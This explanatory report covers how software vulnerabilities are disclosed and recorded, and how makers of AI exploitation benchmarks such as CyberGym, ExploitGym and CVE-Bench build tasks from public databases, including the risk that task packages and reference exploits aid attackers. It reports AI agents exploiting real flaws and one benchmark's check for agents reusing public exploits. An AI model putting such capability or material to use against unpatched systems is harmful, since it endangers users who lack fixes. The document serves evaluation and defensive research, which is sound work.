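# Responsible disclosure and the use of public vulnerability databases in AI exploitation benchmarks

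## How software vulnerabilities are reported, recorded and turned into tests for AI

A software vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make a program do what its owner forbids, such as handing over private files or running a stranger's code. An exploitation benchmark is a set of tests that measures how well an AI system can use such flaws to attack software. Many benchmark makers choose vulnerabilities from public records, where companies, volunteers and governments have listed known ones for more than two decades so that people can protect themselves.

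Public vulnerability records exist to help defenders, but benchmarks use them to measure how well AI can exploit flaws. Security researchers and software companies have argued since the 1990s about who should learn of a flaw, how much they should be told, and how soon. Benchmark makers face the same questions. The people who set today's disclosure rules had human finders and attackers in mind, but some of the best-known rules changed in November 2026 because of AI.

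### One vulnerability from discovery to attack

Suppose a programmer made a mistake six years ago in an open-source library that opens image files, and nobody has noticed it. A web browser, a few phone makers and several versions of Linux use the library. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) calls this stage the "latent flaw" and lists six later stages: discovery, notification, validation, resolution, release and follow-up. The list is old but still a useful outline of the process.

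When a researcher finds a vulnerability that the maintainer (whoever looks after the code) does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, it is called a *zero-day*. To confirm the finding, the researcher makes a *proof of concept*, or PoC, which is an input that shows the vulnerability is real, often by crashing the program, without carrying out an attack. Some papers call this a "proof of vulnerability". An *exploit* is a working attack that uses the vulnerability to achieve a result, such as running forbidden code. Christey and Wysopal thought finders should make a reasonable effort to check that a flaw was real, repeatable and new, but did not have to write an exploit. They also warned vendors (their word for anyone who produces software, paid or unpaid) against treating a crash as only a crash, since someone with more skill might later build on it.

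The researcher then sends the maintainer a private report with the proof of concept (PoC). If the maintainer doesn't answer, the researcher can go to a coordinator, a third party that passes reports along and helps settle disputes. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Many researchers also set a date on which they will publish. The time between the report and that date is the *disclosure window*, traditionally 90 days.

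Suppose the maintainer repairs the library on day 47. This fix to the original project is the *upstream patch*. Each of those phones remains vulnerable until the phone maker builds the fix into its own software and sends it out, and the owner installs it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used software, distinguished two delays. The "upstream patch gap" lasts from the library's fix until the phone maker has integrated it. The "patch gap", as most people use the term, lasts from the release of a fix until the user installs it. Willis reported that for chips and their drivers, the upstream delay significantly extends a vulnerability's life.

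Around the time of the fix, the maintainer or the coordinator usually publishes an advisory about the flaw and a *CVE record*, a numbered public entry for one vulnerability in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. In the process CERT/CC describes for its own cases, the record also goes to the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which publishes its own entry. The flaw is now an *n-day*, a publicly known vulnerability that has a fix, though many users may not have installed it.

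An attack can come at any point along this path. A criminal may have found the flaw before the researcher did, or may wait for the patch and study what changed. Christey and Wysopal told vendors in 2002 not to assume that leaving out details would stop attackers, because the source code or the patch reveals so much. Google Project Zero (2019) likewise regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to public disclosure, even when nobody has labelled it a security fix. Releasing a patch therefore raises the risk, for a while, to people who haven't installed it.

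### Full, responsible and coordinated disclosure

In the early years of computer networks, secrecy about vulnerabilities was the norm, as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalled in the newsletter Crypto-Gram (2001). Supporters of the opposite approach, *full disclosure*, wanted to put pressure on vendors by publishing every detail to everyone at the same time. Schneier had described the reasoning in Crypto-Gram (2000). Users stay exposed until the vendor issues a patch and an administrator installs it, so anything that makes the vendor hurry shortens the exposure. He added that this works a lot better in theory than in practice.

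Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued the vendors' side sharply in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, after a year of destructive computer worms that included Code Red and Nimda. Culp blamed security researchers who published step-by-step attack instructions, and pointed out that every one of the worms used a flaw with published instructions and that some had copied the published code down to the file names. Culp argued that administrators don't need to know how a flaw works to install a fix, any more than a person needs to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin.

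The copied file names are good evidence that publication saved the worm writers some work, but they don't show that the worms would never have existed otherwise. Culp conceded that people could still write worms even under the best rules. Vendors had also released patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases up to a year before, so the worms exploited n-days, and the failure was that the patches hadn't been installed. Full disclosure was supposed to make *vendors* act faster, and the worms are little evidence of whether it did. Schneier answered in the following month's newsletter, accusing Microsoft of leading an effort to restrict the flow of vulnerability information. His reply also offered a neutral way to frame the dispute, the "window of exposure", which is the area under a curve showing the danger from one flaw over time. Both sides want to shrink that area but disagree about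 how.

Christey and Wysopal proposed *responsible disclosure* as a compromise in a February 2002 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. They wanted vendors to acknowledge a report within seven days and try to fix the flaw within 30. After the fix, a vendor could ask the finder to withhold the details for a grace period of up to 30 more days, so that customers had time to update. Finders were to grant extensions to vendors acting in good faith. The two withdrew the draft a month later (Fisher, 2002, *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*), but the term remained in use.

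By 2010 the term "responsible disclosure" was in dispute. In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris explained that most vendors took "responsible" to mean telling the vendor and no one else until a patch came out. Google's security team objected that this made every other approach sound irresponsible, when leaving a flaw open for months could also be irresponsible. According to Dark Reading's *Google Seeks Redefinition Of 'Responsible Disclosure'*, the team wanted vendors to fix critical bugs in widely used software within 60 days. CERT/CC rejects the word "responsible" as too vague in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, since merely informing a vendor may not get a fix to anyone.

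Microsoft replaced the term "responsible disclosure" with *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the vendor or a coordinator privately and the vendor gets a chance to produce a tested fix before the details are published. If attacks have already begun, the finder and vendor can warn the public earlier. Matt Thomlinson admitted in Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that this differed little from what "responsible" had meant. The new approach still didn't settle what happens when the finder and vendor can't agree on a date, which had caused most of the bad feeling. Today people use "coordinated disclosure" broadly to mean telling the maintainer privately and publishing after a fix or an agreed time.

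### What a deadline is for

Under a disclosure deadline, the finder publishes a flaw after a set number of days, and the vendor knows this from the start. CERT/CC adopted the oldest of the well-known deadlines in October 2000 and still applies it. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish earlier if the flaw is being actively exploited, or later if fixing it requires a change to a technical standard. It considers 45 days tough for a large organisation and sees no realistic benefit in a shorter limit. It defends publishing without a fix because, in its experience, people who see no qualified body disclosing flaws often feel they must publish on their own to make the vendor act.

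Project Zero adopted a 90-day deadline after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors set the date. Many fixes had taken over six months, and some never came. By July 2025, the team counted 2,131 flaws reported under the deadline, of which 95 had become public without a patch, a fix rate of 95.5%. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. These are the team's own before-and-after figures, with no comparison group, and Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors moved its reports ahead of those without a deadline, which then waited longer. The figures still show that vendors can meet a 90-day deadline for reports of this quality, but not whether a couple of volunteers could meet it for large numbers of reports.

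Project Zero has changed its disclosure rule several times. At first the team could publish as soon as the vendor had fixed a flaw. In 2020 it tried waiting the full 90 days even if the vendor fixed the flaw sooner. From 2021 it used "90+30", which gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix. In 2025 Willis added an early public notice, within about a week of each report, that named the product but gave no technical details. On 13 November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced the present rule, "Full 90", under which the team publishes details 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. The limit drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Exceptions include flaws already under attack, which fall under a separate Google policy with a usual limit of seven days.

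The table shows how each rule applies to two example flaws from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, one fixed on day 47 and the other on day 83. It does not include extensions.

| Rule | Fix on day 47: details public | Fix on day 83: details public |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, 45 days | Day 45, 2 days before the fix | Day 45, 38 days before the fix |
| Project Zero, 90+30 (2021 to November 2026) | Day 77, 30 days after | Day 113, 30 days after |
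| Project Zero, Full 90 (now) | Day 90, 43 days after | Day 90, 7 days after |
| Project Zero, Full 60 (from February 2027) | Day 60, 13 days after | Day 60, 23 days before |
| Project Zero, Full 30 (from January 2028) | Day 30, 17 days before | Day 30, 53 days before |

The table holds the date of the fix constant, which is a little unfair to shorter deadlines, since they are meant to bring that date forward. Benchmark builders have never been able to safely assume that a public vulnerability has been fixed. With shorter deadlines, fewer vulnerabilities will be fixed by the time they become public unless vendors release fixes faster.

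Silvanovich gave AI as the reason for the change. Language models make it more likely that several people, some of them criminals, will find the same flaw. They also help attackers work back from a patch to the flaw so quickly that Silvanovich now treats the delay as roughly zero, while calling that an imperfect model. Withholding details for 30 days while users install the patch gives little protection if attackers don't need those details. The team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) introduced a similar cut three days later, also citing the chance that others will find the same flaw.

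In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, an open-source maintainer, had already written to a security mailing list about being "sorely tempted" to stop handling AI-found flaws in private, assuming that anyone else with a model could find them too. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes the message and replies to it. Vendors whom Project Zero consulted were more worried about changing too fast. They feared that an abrupt change would expose users to unfixed flaws and that vendors who couldn't meet the deadline would stop trying, so Project Zero made the schedule gradual.

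Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers, because turning one of its reports into a practical attack takes substantial work. If models now do much of that work, this argument is weaker, and the case for deadlines depends more on the other premise, that attackers probably already know about the flaw.

Those rules are for finders, while the international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish remedies. ISO (2018) makes a disclosure timeline an optional part of a vendor's policy and accepts that no single fixed process can fit every case, so the standard doesn't settle how many days should pass before disclosure. ISO confirmed the text in 2024 and now lists it for revision.

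### From a public record to a test

The vulnerability in the image library now has a CVE record and a patch. To turn it into a test, a benchmark maker needs an *agent*, which is a language model connected to tools so that it can run commands, read the results and decide what to try next. The maker also needs a copy of the library from before the patch, running in an isolated environment, which is a virtual computer that can't connect to anyone else's machines. The maker gives the agent a goal, and a program checks automatically whether the agent has reached it, because reading through thousands of attempts by hand would take too long.

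The *task package* is everything the benchmark supplies for one vulnerability: the description, the code, the test environment and sometimes a PoC or the patch. The difficulty of the task depends heavily on how much of the package the agent sees. The benchmark's makers may also have a *reference exploit*, a working attack that shows the task can be solved. Without one, a score of zero could mean either that the agent is weak or that the task is impossible.

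Tests also differ in what the agent has to do. In some, it only has to *reproduce* the flaw by producing a proof of concept (PoC). The checker can run the agent's input on the old version of the library and on the patched one. If only the old version crashes, the agent has very probably hit the flaw in the record. In other tests, the agent has to *exploit* the flaw. The test's maker might hide a random string where no outsider should be able to read it, and count a success only when the agent returns the string.

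Reproducing a flaw is very different from using it in an attack, though people confuse the two. Project Zero has long defended releasing proof-of-concept (PoC) code by arguing that almost none of it can be used in an attack without substantial further work. An agent that reproduces 60% of the flaws in a benchmark might be able to attack far fewer than 60% of the affected programs, and its reproduction score doesn't measure how many.

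Early evaluators mostly avoided real flaws and instead borrowed puzzles from "capture the flag" contests, in which organisers plant a weakness in a small program and players compete to recover a hidden string. These puzzles are easy and safe to share because nobody depends on the program. But they are a rather poor guide to real attacks, because each is designed to be solvable, usually in a few hours, while a real library may have hundreds of thousands of lines of code and a flaw that nobody intended. Players also often publish their solutions, which can then end up in the text used to train models. This leads to *contamination*, in which a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or answers in training, so its score partly measures memory.

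AI agents have also become better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) report that commonly used models showed limited ability in 2023, but prototypes matched junior penetration testers (people whom companies hire to break into their own systems) in 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days across major operating systems and browsers. Puzzle scores are a poor measure of the danger such agents pose to real software. Benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities measure it more closely, and their makers can use the patches to check answers reliably.

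But real vulnerabilities bring back the problem of contamination, because the record, the patch and any discussion of them are public. The usual remedy is to choose flaws that became public after the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. Newer flaws are less likely to be in the training data, but using them is also less safe because more phones and servers are still running the old version of the library.

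A task package for a new vulnerability would be useful to an attacker. It provides a working copy of the vulnerable program, ready to practise on, and a checker that confirms when an attack succeeds. If it includes a reference exploit, much of the attacker's work is already done. Most of the features that make the package a realistic measure of danger would also help someone carry out an attack.

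One response is *restricted access*, which means giving material or model capabilities only to people whom someone has checked. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Restricting access to a benchmark makes its scores harder to verify, because outsiders can't see the tasks. Happe and colleagues derive a more general test from the medical rule of doing no harm, under which a tool should be withheld if it lowers the barrier to malicious use significantly more than it aids defence. They note that this conflicts with the full-disclosure tradition. Applying this test to a benchmark requires estimating what the package adds for an attacker who already has the public record and the patch, and what defenders lose if they never see the package.

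## Choosing a database to draw vulnerabilities from

To turn the flaw in the image library into a test, a benchmark maker needs the exact version of the code that contained it, the other software needed to compile that version, an input that triggers the flaw, the patch, and a description to give the agent. Few public databases supply all of this, because they exist to help defenders. The gaps in a database determine how many hours each task takes to build and which kinds of flaw end up in the benchmark.

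### The CVE list and the National Vulnerability Database

The CVE list is the broadest source, covering both commercial and open-source software. The organisation that assigns a vulnerability's CVE number, often the vendor, writes the record. Analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), used to aim to "enrich" every record with details such as the affected products and a severity score. The usual severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10, and 9.0 or more counts as critical.

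In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability record and began enriching only those that meet its priority criteria. It still lists the others but marks them "lowest priority", and users can request the details by email. NIST (2026) reported that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. A backlog had been growing since early 2024, and NIST moved all the records in it from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitting organisation had already provided one.

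NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's CVE disclosures had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Even at its record 2025 pace, NIST could enrich well under half of them.

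A benchmark maker who filters on NVD fields now has to consider why some records have a field filled in and others don't. NIST prioritises flaws that it thinks could do widespread damage, and it has always enriched those that attackers are known to be using, so a search limited to fully enriched records will lean towards such flaws. A search for scores above some threshold will rely more on ratings from the organisations that submitted the records, some of which are rating their own products, and will silently skip any record without a score.

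Work to improve the NVD and the CVE system is under way. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD for AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). One reply, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposes four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system. In September the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set out a framework for improving the quality of CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

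Even a complete NVD entry leaves out most of what a test needs. Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARVO* that the NVD usually has no triggering input or environment for running the old program, and that it records reported patches without checking them. They cite an earlier team that spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 CVEs, or nearly ten hours each.

### Databases that machines fill

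Google started OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to test important open-source projects continuously by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. It compiles each program with *sanitizers*, extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. When an input triggers one of these checks, OSS-Fuzz saves the input, reports the problem to the developers, and reruns the input regularly (daily for most projects) to check for a fix. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects. The saved input gives every entry a proof of concept (PoC), which saves benchmark makers a lot of work.

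The old programs are harder to rebuild. Mei and colleagues picked 100 OSS-Fuzz flaws at random and tried to rebuild each program and trigger its flaw. Google's own tool succeeded on 37. It restores the old version of the main project but not of the libraries that the project depends on, and it failed on all 24 flaws in programs with five or more components. The team's system, ARVO (Atlas of Reproducible Vulnerabilities), restores those libraries too and succeeded on 81, including 21 of the 24.

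By June 2026, the ARVO dataset held 6,138 vulnerabilities from 311 projects, each with its PoC, its patch, and ready-made copies of the program before and after the fix. The team had started from 8,921 vulnerabilities, and some of the rest were left out only because they had not yet been processed, since a large program can take hours to compile. Of the 6,138, 221 (fewer than 4%) have a linked CVE record, so a benchmark maker who searches the CVE list will find mostly different flaws from one who searches OSS-Fuzz.

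Mei and colleagues also found errors in OSS-Fuzz when they rebuilt old programs. About 1,500 of 10,440 records (14.5%) were faulty. Some crashes didn't recur reliably. In other records, OSS-Fuzz had identified the wrong change as the fix. One pointed to an edit of a README file, but the developers didn't repair that flaw until nearly two years later. More than 300 flaws marked as fixed still crashed the latest version of the program. A wrong "fixed" label affects disclosure as well as accuracy, because it can point attackers to a PoC for a flaw that is still open. The team reported its findings to OSS-Fuzz. ARVO has errors too, and a manual check found that about 89% of the patches it had identified were real fixes.

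OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities), another Google database, lists which versions of open-source software each flaw affects. Its OSS-Fuzz portion holds 3,381 flaws with patches. The system reproduces each flaw soon after discovery, when this is easiest, but the collection is skewed towards programs with few dependencies. The OSS-Fuzz flaws in both OSV and ARVO average 0.83 dependencies, compared with 4.05 for ARVO as a whole. OSV also includes flaws that people found by other means, such as reading the code, but those entries have no triggering input.

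For the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, a similar service called syzbot publishes reports from a fuzzer. Each report identifies a kernel version that has the flaw and includes a program that reproduces the crash. Mei and colleagues tried 144 randomly chosen reports. For 44 of them, the identified version was no longer in the main kernel's history. They reproduced 78 of the other 100, and most of the failures probably involved flaws that depend on exact timing.

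### Databases that people fill

The issue tracker for Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser, has bug reports from both people and ClusterFuzz, Google's fuzzing system for the browser. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) explain in *ExploitGym* that the inputs ClusterFuzz finds stay private even when the report is public. Many human reporters attach a proof of concept (PoC) that anyone can download, although these PoCs follow no standard format.

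kernelCTF is a Google programme to which researchers submit working exploits for the Linux kernel. Each entry includes the full exploit and a detailed write-up, along with the kernel it works against, so nobody has to wonder whether the flaw is exploitable.

Companies also run *bug bounty* programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. For *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) chose published bounty reports because a payment shows that the organisation checked the flaw and thought it worth money. Payment can come only after weeks or months of messages. The reports are often unclear, with steps missing from the instructions. Some have no patch, so the team wrote one.

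| Source | What an entry usually offers | What is missing or private |
|---|---|---|
| CVE list and NVD | Description, often a severity score | PoC, environment, a checked patch |
| OSV | Affected versions, often a patch | PoC, for flaws not found by fuzzing |
| OSS-Fuzz | PoC, the range of changes that includes the fix | Old build environment; about one record in seven is faulty |
| ARVO | PoC, patch, working copies before and after the fix | Flaws that cause no crash |
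| Chromium issue tracker | Patch; a PoC with many human reports | Inputs found by fuzzing |
| syzbot | Reproducing program, kernel version | A reliable way to trigger timing flaws |
| kernelCTF | Full exploit, write-up, kernel | Flaws that nobody has exploited |
| Bug bounty reports | Explanation, steps, amount paid | Some of the steps, sometimes the patch |

### Two benchmarks of 40 vulnerabilities

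Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) built *CVE-Bench* from the NVD. They considered every CVE published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept those in free, open-source web applications. They excluded flaws that occur on only one platform, such as Windows, and any they couldn't reproduce. The remaining 40 all have a CVSS score of at least 9.0. Twelve are in content management systems such as WordPress, and seven are in AI or machine-learning tools. The team made a reference exploit for each, which took 5 to 24 hours of work, including setting up the application.

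That window opened a few months after the NVD's backlog began, so NIST may not have scored some of that spring's worst flaws when the team was choosing. Excluding flaws that the team couldn't reproduce more clearly favours applications that are easy to install and flaws with good public explanations, both of which might also make an agent's job easier.

Later auditing found problems with how the original version of CVE-Bench measured success. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that version 2.0 included fixes for these problems and that version 2.1.0 replaced one of the goals, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

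BountyBench also has 40 vulnerabilities, from 25 open-source systems. The bounties ranged from $10 to $30,485, and 85% of the reports became public in 2024 or 2025. The team prepared and tested an exploit for each flaw. The flaws fall under nine of the ten categories in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web security risks. Many of them are ones no fuzzer would detect. For example, one let a customer of a web service delete another customer's project because the code never checked who owned it, and the deletion causes no crash for a fuzzer to detect.

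CVE-Bench's 40 vulnerabilities are too few to measure an agent's success rate precisely. In 2025 the best agents exploited up to 13% of them, or about 5, when given the NVD's description and five attempts. If the 40 were a random sample of similar flaws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 26%. The same score on 1,500 flaws would narrow the range to roughly 11% to 14%. But building tasks by hand takes a long time, and at 24 hours each, the top of Zhu and colleagues' range, 1,500 of them would take 36,000 hours.

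### How CyberGym's makers filtered OSS-Fuzz

CyberGym has 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) say they began with every entry in ARVO. The newest ARVO entry was then from 31 July 2024, so they went directly to OSS-Fuzz for flaws disclosed up to 21 April 2025. After filtering, 1,368 vulnerabilities from ARVO and 139 newer ones remained. The main task is to reproduce a flaw, given the old code and a short description.

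The first difficulty was that ARVO had no descriptions suited to the task. The team had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rephrase the developer's message accompanying each patch as a description of the flaw. A poor message would have left the agent with almost no information, so GPT-4.1 first judged whether each one was good enough. Each message had to describe the flaw or its fix in at least one full sentence, or identify the flaw's location in the code.

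The team's instructions to the model included real examples of messages to reject. One, "Fix illegal memory access", was too vague. Another was only a link to a bug report, and a third named the type of flaw but not its cause or location. The model also rejected any message that described several fixes, because an input that triggers any one of the repaired flaws will crash the old version but not the new one, which makes grading ambiguous.

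Next, the team ran each PoC on both versions of the program and kept the entry only if the flaw could be reproduced. This removed the kind of faulty records that Mei and colleagues later counted. Finally, the team removed duplicates so that the benchmark would not count one flaw more than once. OSS-Fuzz often reports the same flaw several times because different inputs reach it by different routes, and ARVO deliberately keeps these duplicates, which are useful for testing whether a repair is thorough. The team excluded entries that shared a patch, and used the record of where each program crashed to find and exclude near-identical programs.

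Two of the researchers checked the first filter by reviewing 150 entries it had kept and 150 it had rejected. Six of the kept entries (4%) lacked the information needed to locate the flaw, and ten of the rejected ones should have been kept. The model therefore applied the rule well. But the rule favours projects whose developers write informative messages, an effect the audit didn't measure. Projects whose developers keep messages vague to avoid alerting attackers will tend to be left out of the benchmark.

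Of the 1,507 flaws found by fuzzing, 260 come from three projects, binutils, Ghostscript and FFmpeg, although 62% come from outside the ten projects with the most flaws. By the sanitizers' labels, about 59% of the flaws make a program read memory that it shouldn't, and about 14% make it write there. Such writes are often more useful to an attacker because they can change what the program does next. Wang and colleagues warn that the labels may not reflect the underlying cause, so the split is only a rough guide to how dangerous the flaws are.

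### What ExploitGym added

In ExploitGym, the agent starts with a PoC and has to turn it into an exploit that runs code without permission, so causing a crash is not enough. The benchmark has 898 vulnerabilities in three groups.

The largest group contains 520 vulnerabilities in ordinary programs and libraries from 161 projects. Most come from CyberGym, and the team added flaws from OSV that people had found without fuzzing, if the entry identified a specific patch. They dropped some programs that run scripts, such as mruby, because these already let a script use files or system commands. An agent could have passed the test without exploiting a flaw in memory handling.

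Another 185 come from V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The team used only reports filed after 2024, when one of V8's main defences was on by default, so that tests with the defence switched on would be realistic. They found 403 candidates with both a PoC and an identified patch, but fewer than half passed validation.

The remaining 193 are Linux kernel flaws from kernelCTF and syzbot. The team limited the syzbot selection to serious memory and timing flaws on the most common type of PC processor, and kept one report per underlying flaw.

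### How the source affects the score

Fuzzers and people find different flaws, and agents do better on some than on others. The clearest evidence comes from V8, for which ExploitGym includes both kinds of report. Agents succeeded more often on flaws that people had reported than on those from ClusterFuzz. Wang and colleagues think this is because human reports tend to concern more serious flaws with an obvious use, while many crashes found by fuzzing are shallow. Using only one of the two sources would have changed the same agents' score on V8.

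Severity similarly affects the result. CVE-Bench contains only critical flaws, so it measures how well agents exploit the most severe public flaws. A payment in BountyBench shows that someone thought a flaw was worth paying for, though a payment of $10 may indicate little concern. OSS-Fuzz, by contrast, automatically classifies whether a crash is likely to be a security problem, using the sanitizer's report and the place where the program stopped.

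ExploitGym acknowledges that some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit, and it doesn't have a reference exploit for every task. With two hours per task and the usual defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, or 17%. All the runs together, including some with six hours per task, exploited 239 different flaws. If only those 239 were exploitable, Mythos Preview's score would be 66%. The true figure is probably between 17% and 66%, since kernelCTF supplies further flaws that are certainly exploitable. A low score on ExploitGym is therefore poor evidence that an agent is harmless, though a high score is still good evidence that it can exploit vulnerabilities.

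CVE-Bench and BountyBench avoid this uncertainty because they have a working exploit for every task. CyberGym mostly avoids it too, since an agent only has to trigger a flaw, and OSS-Fuzz has already supplied an input that does so. ExploitGym's kernelCTF tasks are also known to be solvable, but the exploits that prove it are public. A model may have read them in training, or an agent with internet access might find them. ExploitGym removed the exploitation details from the kernelCTF descriptions and used a second AI agent to check every apparent success for signs that the first had reproduced a known public exploit.

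All four benchmarks use only open-source software because anyone can rebuild an old version of it. The CVE list also covers commercial products, but Zhu and colleagues left those out, and ExploitGym has no tasks for Windows, iOS or Android. In CyberGym, BountyBench and ExploitGym, the agent also gets the source code, so their scores are weak evidence of how well an agent could attack a product whose code it can't read.

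## Checking that a fix exists and has had time to spread

Benchmark makers use the patch to grade answers and also give it as their main reason for thinking a benchmark is safe to publish. A patch protects only the people who have installed it, so this reason is weaker than it seems.

### What benchmark makers require

CyberGym has the strictest stated rule. Wang and colleagues write in its ethics statement that developers had patched every vulnerability at least three months before it entered the dataset, and conclude that the dataset "does not pose immediate risk" to other software. ExploitGym, which came out about a year later with the same lead author, draws the same conclusion but requires only that an upstream patch existed before inclusion, with no waiting period.

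The two rules differ less in practice than their wording suggests. Most of ExploitGym's 520 flaws in ordinary programs come from CyberGym, whose newest entries became public in April 2025, so those flaws had been public for more than a year when ExploitGym appeared in May 2026. The lack of a waiting period matters more for the browser and Linux kernel flaws that the team collected itself, but the V8 flaw it describes in most detail dates from October 2025, about seven months before ExploitGym appeared.

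Other benchmark makers say less about timing. KEX-bench tests whether agents can gain particular kinds of control over the Linux and Windows kernels, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in memory. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, say that all its flaws are public and have patches, but don't mention a waiting period. Of the 40 CVE numbers they list, 36 are from 2024 or earlier and none is from 2026, so most of the flaws are old anyway. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, use 41 V8 flaws that already had patches and were reported in 2024 or later. They set a maximum age for the flaws but no minimum.

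In *MobileCyBench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents instead look for any flaw they can find in 13 Android apps. The team identifies which flaw an agent used by replaying its attack on a vulnerable copy of the app and on a patched one. It can add such pairs later without running the agents again, so the list of identified flaws can grow as fixes ship. But when the paper came out, the team could already identify all 23 of the new flaws it had reported, though maintainers had patched only 7, so it presumably made many of the patched copies itself. Those copies are good enough for grading, but users aren't protected until the maintainers release a fix.

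None of these rules depends on whether users have installed the patch.

### From an upstream patch to a protected user

A patched flaw remains a risk to anyone who hasn't yet installed the patch. CyberGym accounts for this delay in one of its settings, which gives the agent the patch to simulate the period when a fix exists but few people have it. Wang and colleagues note that attackers routinely study patches during this period to attack systems that don't have them yet.

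The image library shows why the period can be long. Its maintainer first fixes the public source code. Most people don't build software from source, so they don't get the fix until the next release, and a small project may go weeks between releases. Linux distributors then have to prepare their own packages. Many support an older version of the library for years and have to adapt the fix to that version and test it.

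Companies that embed the library in their products have a separate copy to update. They first have to notice that the fix matters to them, which is harder if the maintainer described it vaguely to avoid alerting attackers. This also happens with much larger projects. Lee and Brumley point out that V8 is part of Chrome, Microsoft's Edge browser and Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers. A fix in V8 therefore has to be included in releases from several companies and projects, each with its own schedule.

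The owner of the phone or server still has to install the update. A browser can install it automatically and finish the next time it restarts, while a hospital may have to test the update before finding an hour when it can take the server down. Some devices never get the fix, because the manufacturer stopped issuing updates for that model years ago.

It can be hard to tell whether a product has been fixed. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero often exchanges several messages with a vendor before the two agree, especially about code that outsiders can't see. Some vendors now respond to a report by temporarily switching off the vulnerable feature, which will make it harder to tell. Under its new policy, Project Zero will keep tracking whether flaws have fixes and will tell the public about any that don't, but whether a flaw is fixed no longer affects the publication date. Benchmark makers who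 use Project Zero's reports will have to check the status of each flaw themselves.

### How quickly people install fixes

Outsiders find it hard to measure how many users have installed a fix because they can't see inside most phones or company networks. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), a personal web page that compiles industry figures, puts the time to fix serious flaws at roughly 48 to 76 days, with no improvement expected in 2026. If this is about right, many organisations take more than 30 days to act but less than three months. But the estimate is for web software, its 2026 value is a projection, and it is a poor guide to how long a fix in an image library takes to reach a phone.

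Attackers' behaviour gives some indirect evidence that machines can remain unpatched for years. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities and attacks, includes data from *honeypots*, decoy computers that record attempted break-ins. In the first week of September 2026, attackers were still trying to exploit a 2017 flaw in PHPUnit, a tool for testing web code, and a 2018 flaw in Fortinet's security appliances. Attempts on decoys don't show whether attacks on real machines succeed, and automated attempts take almost no effort, so attackers might keep making them out of habit. Still, it would be surprising if they never found an unpatched machine.

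The honeypots also miss about three quarters of the flaws in the catalogues of known attacks. They have recorded attempts on 45% of the catalogued flaws in network devices, but only 2% of those in operating systems and none of those in Apple products. A lack of recorded attempts on a flaw is therefore very weak evidence that it is safe to publish a working copy of the vulnerable program.

### How soon attacks begin

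The best-known measure of attackers' speed is "time-to-exploit", from the Google-owned security company Mandiant. It is the time from a patch's release to the first observed attack. According to *The find-fix asymmetry*, it fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22, 5 days in 2023, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that the first observed attack came before the patch.

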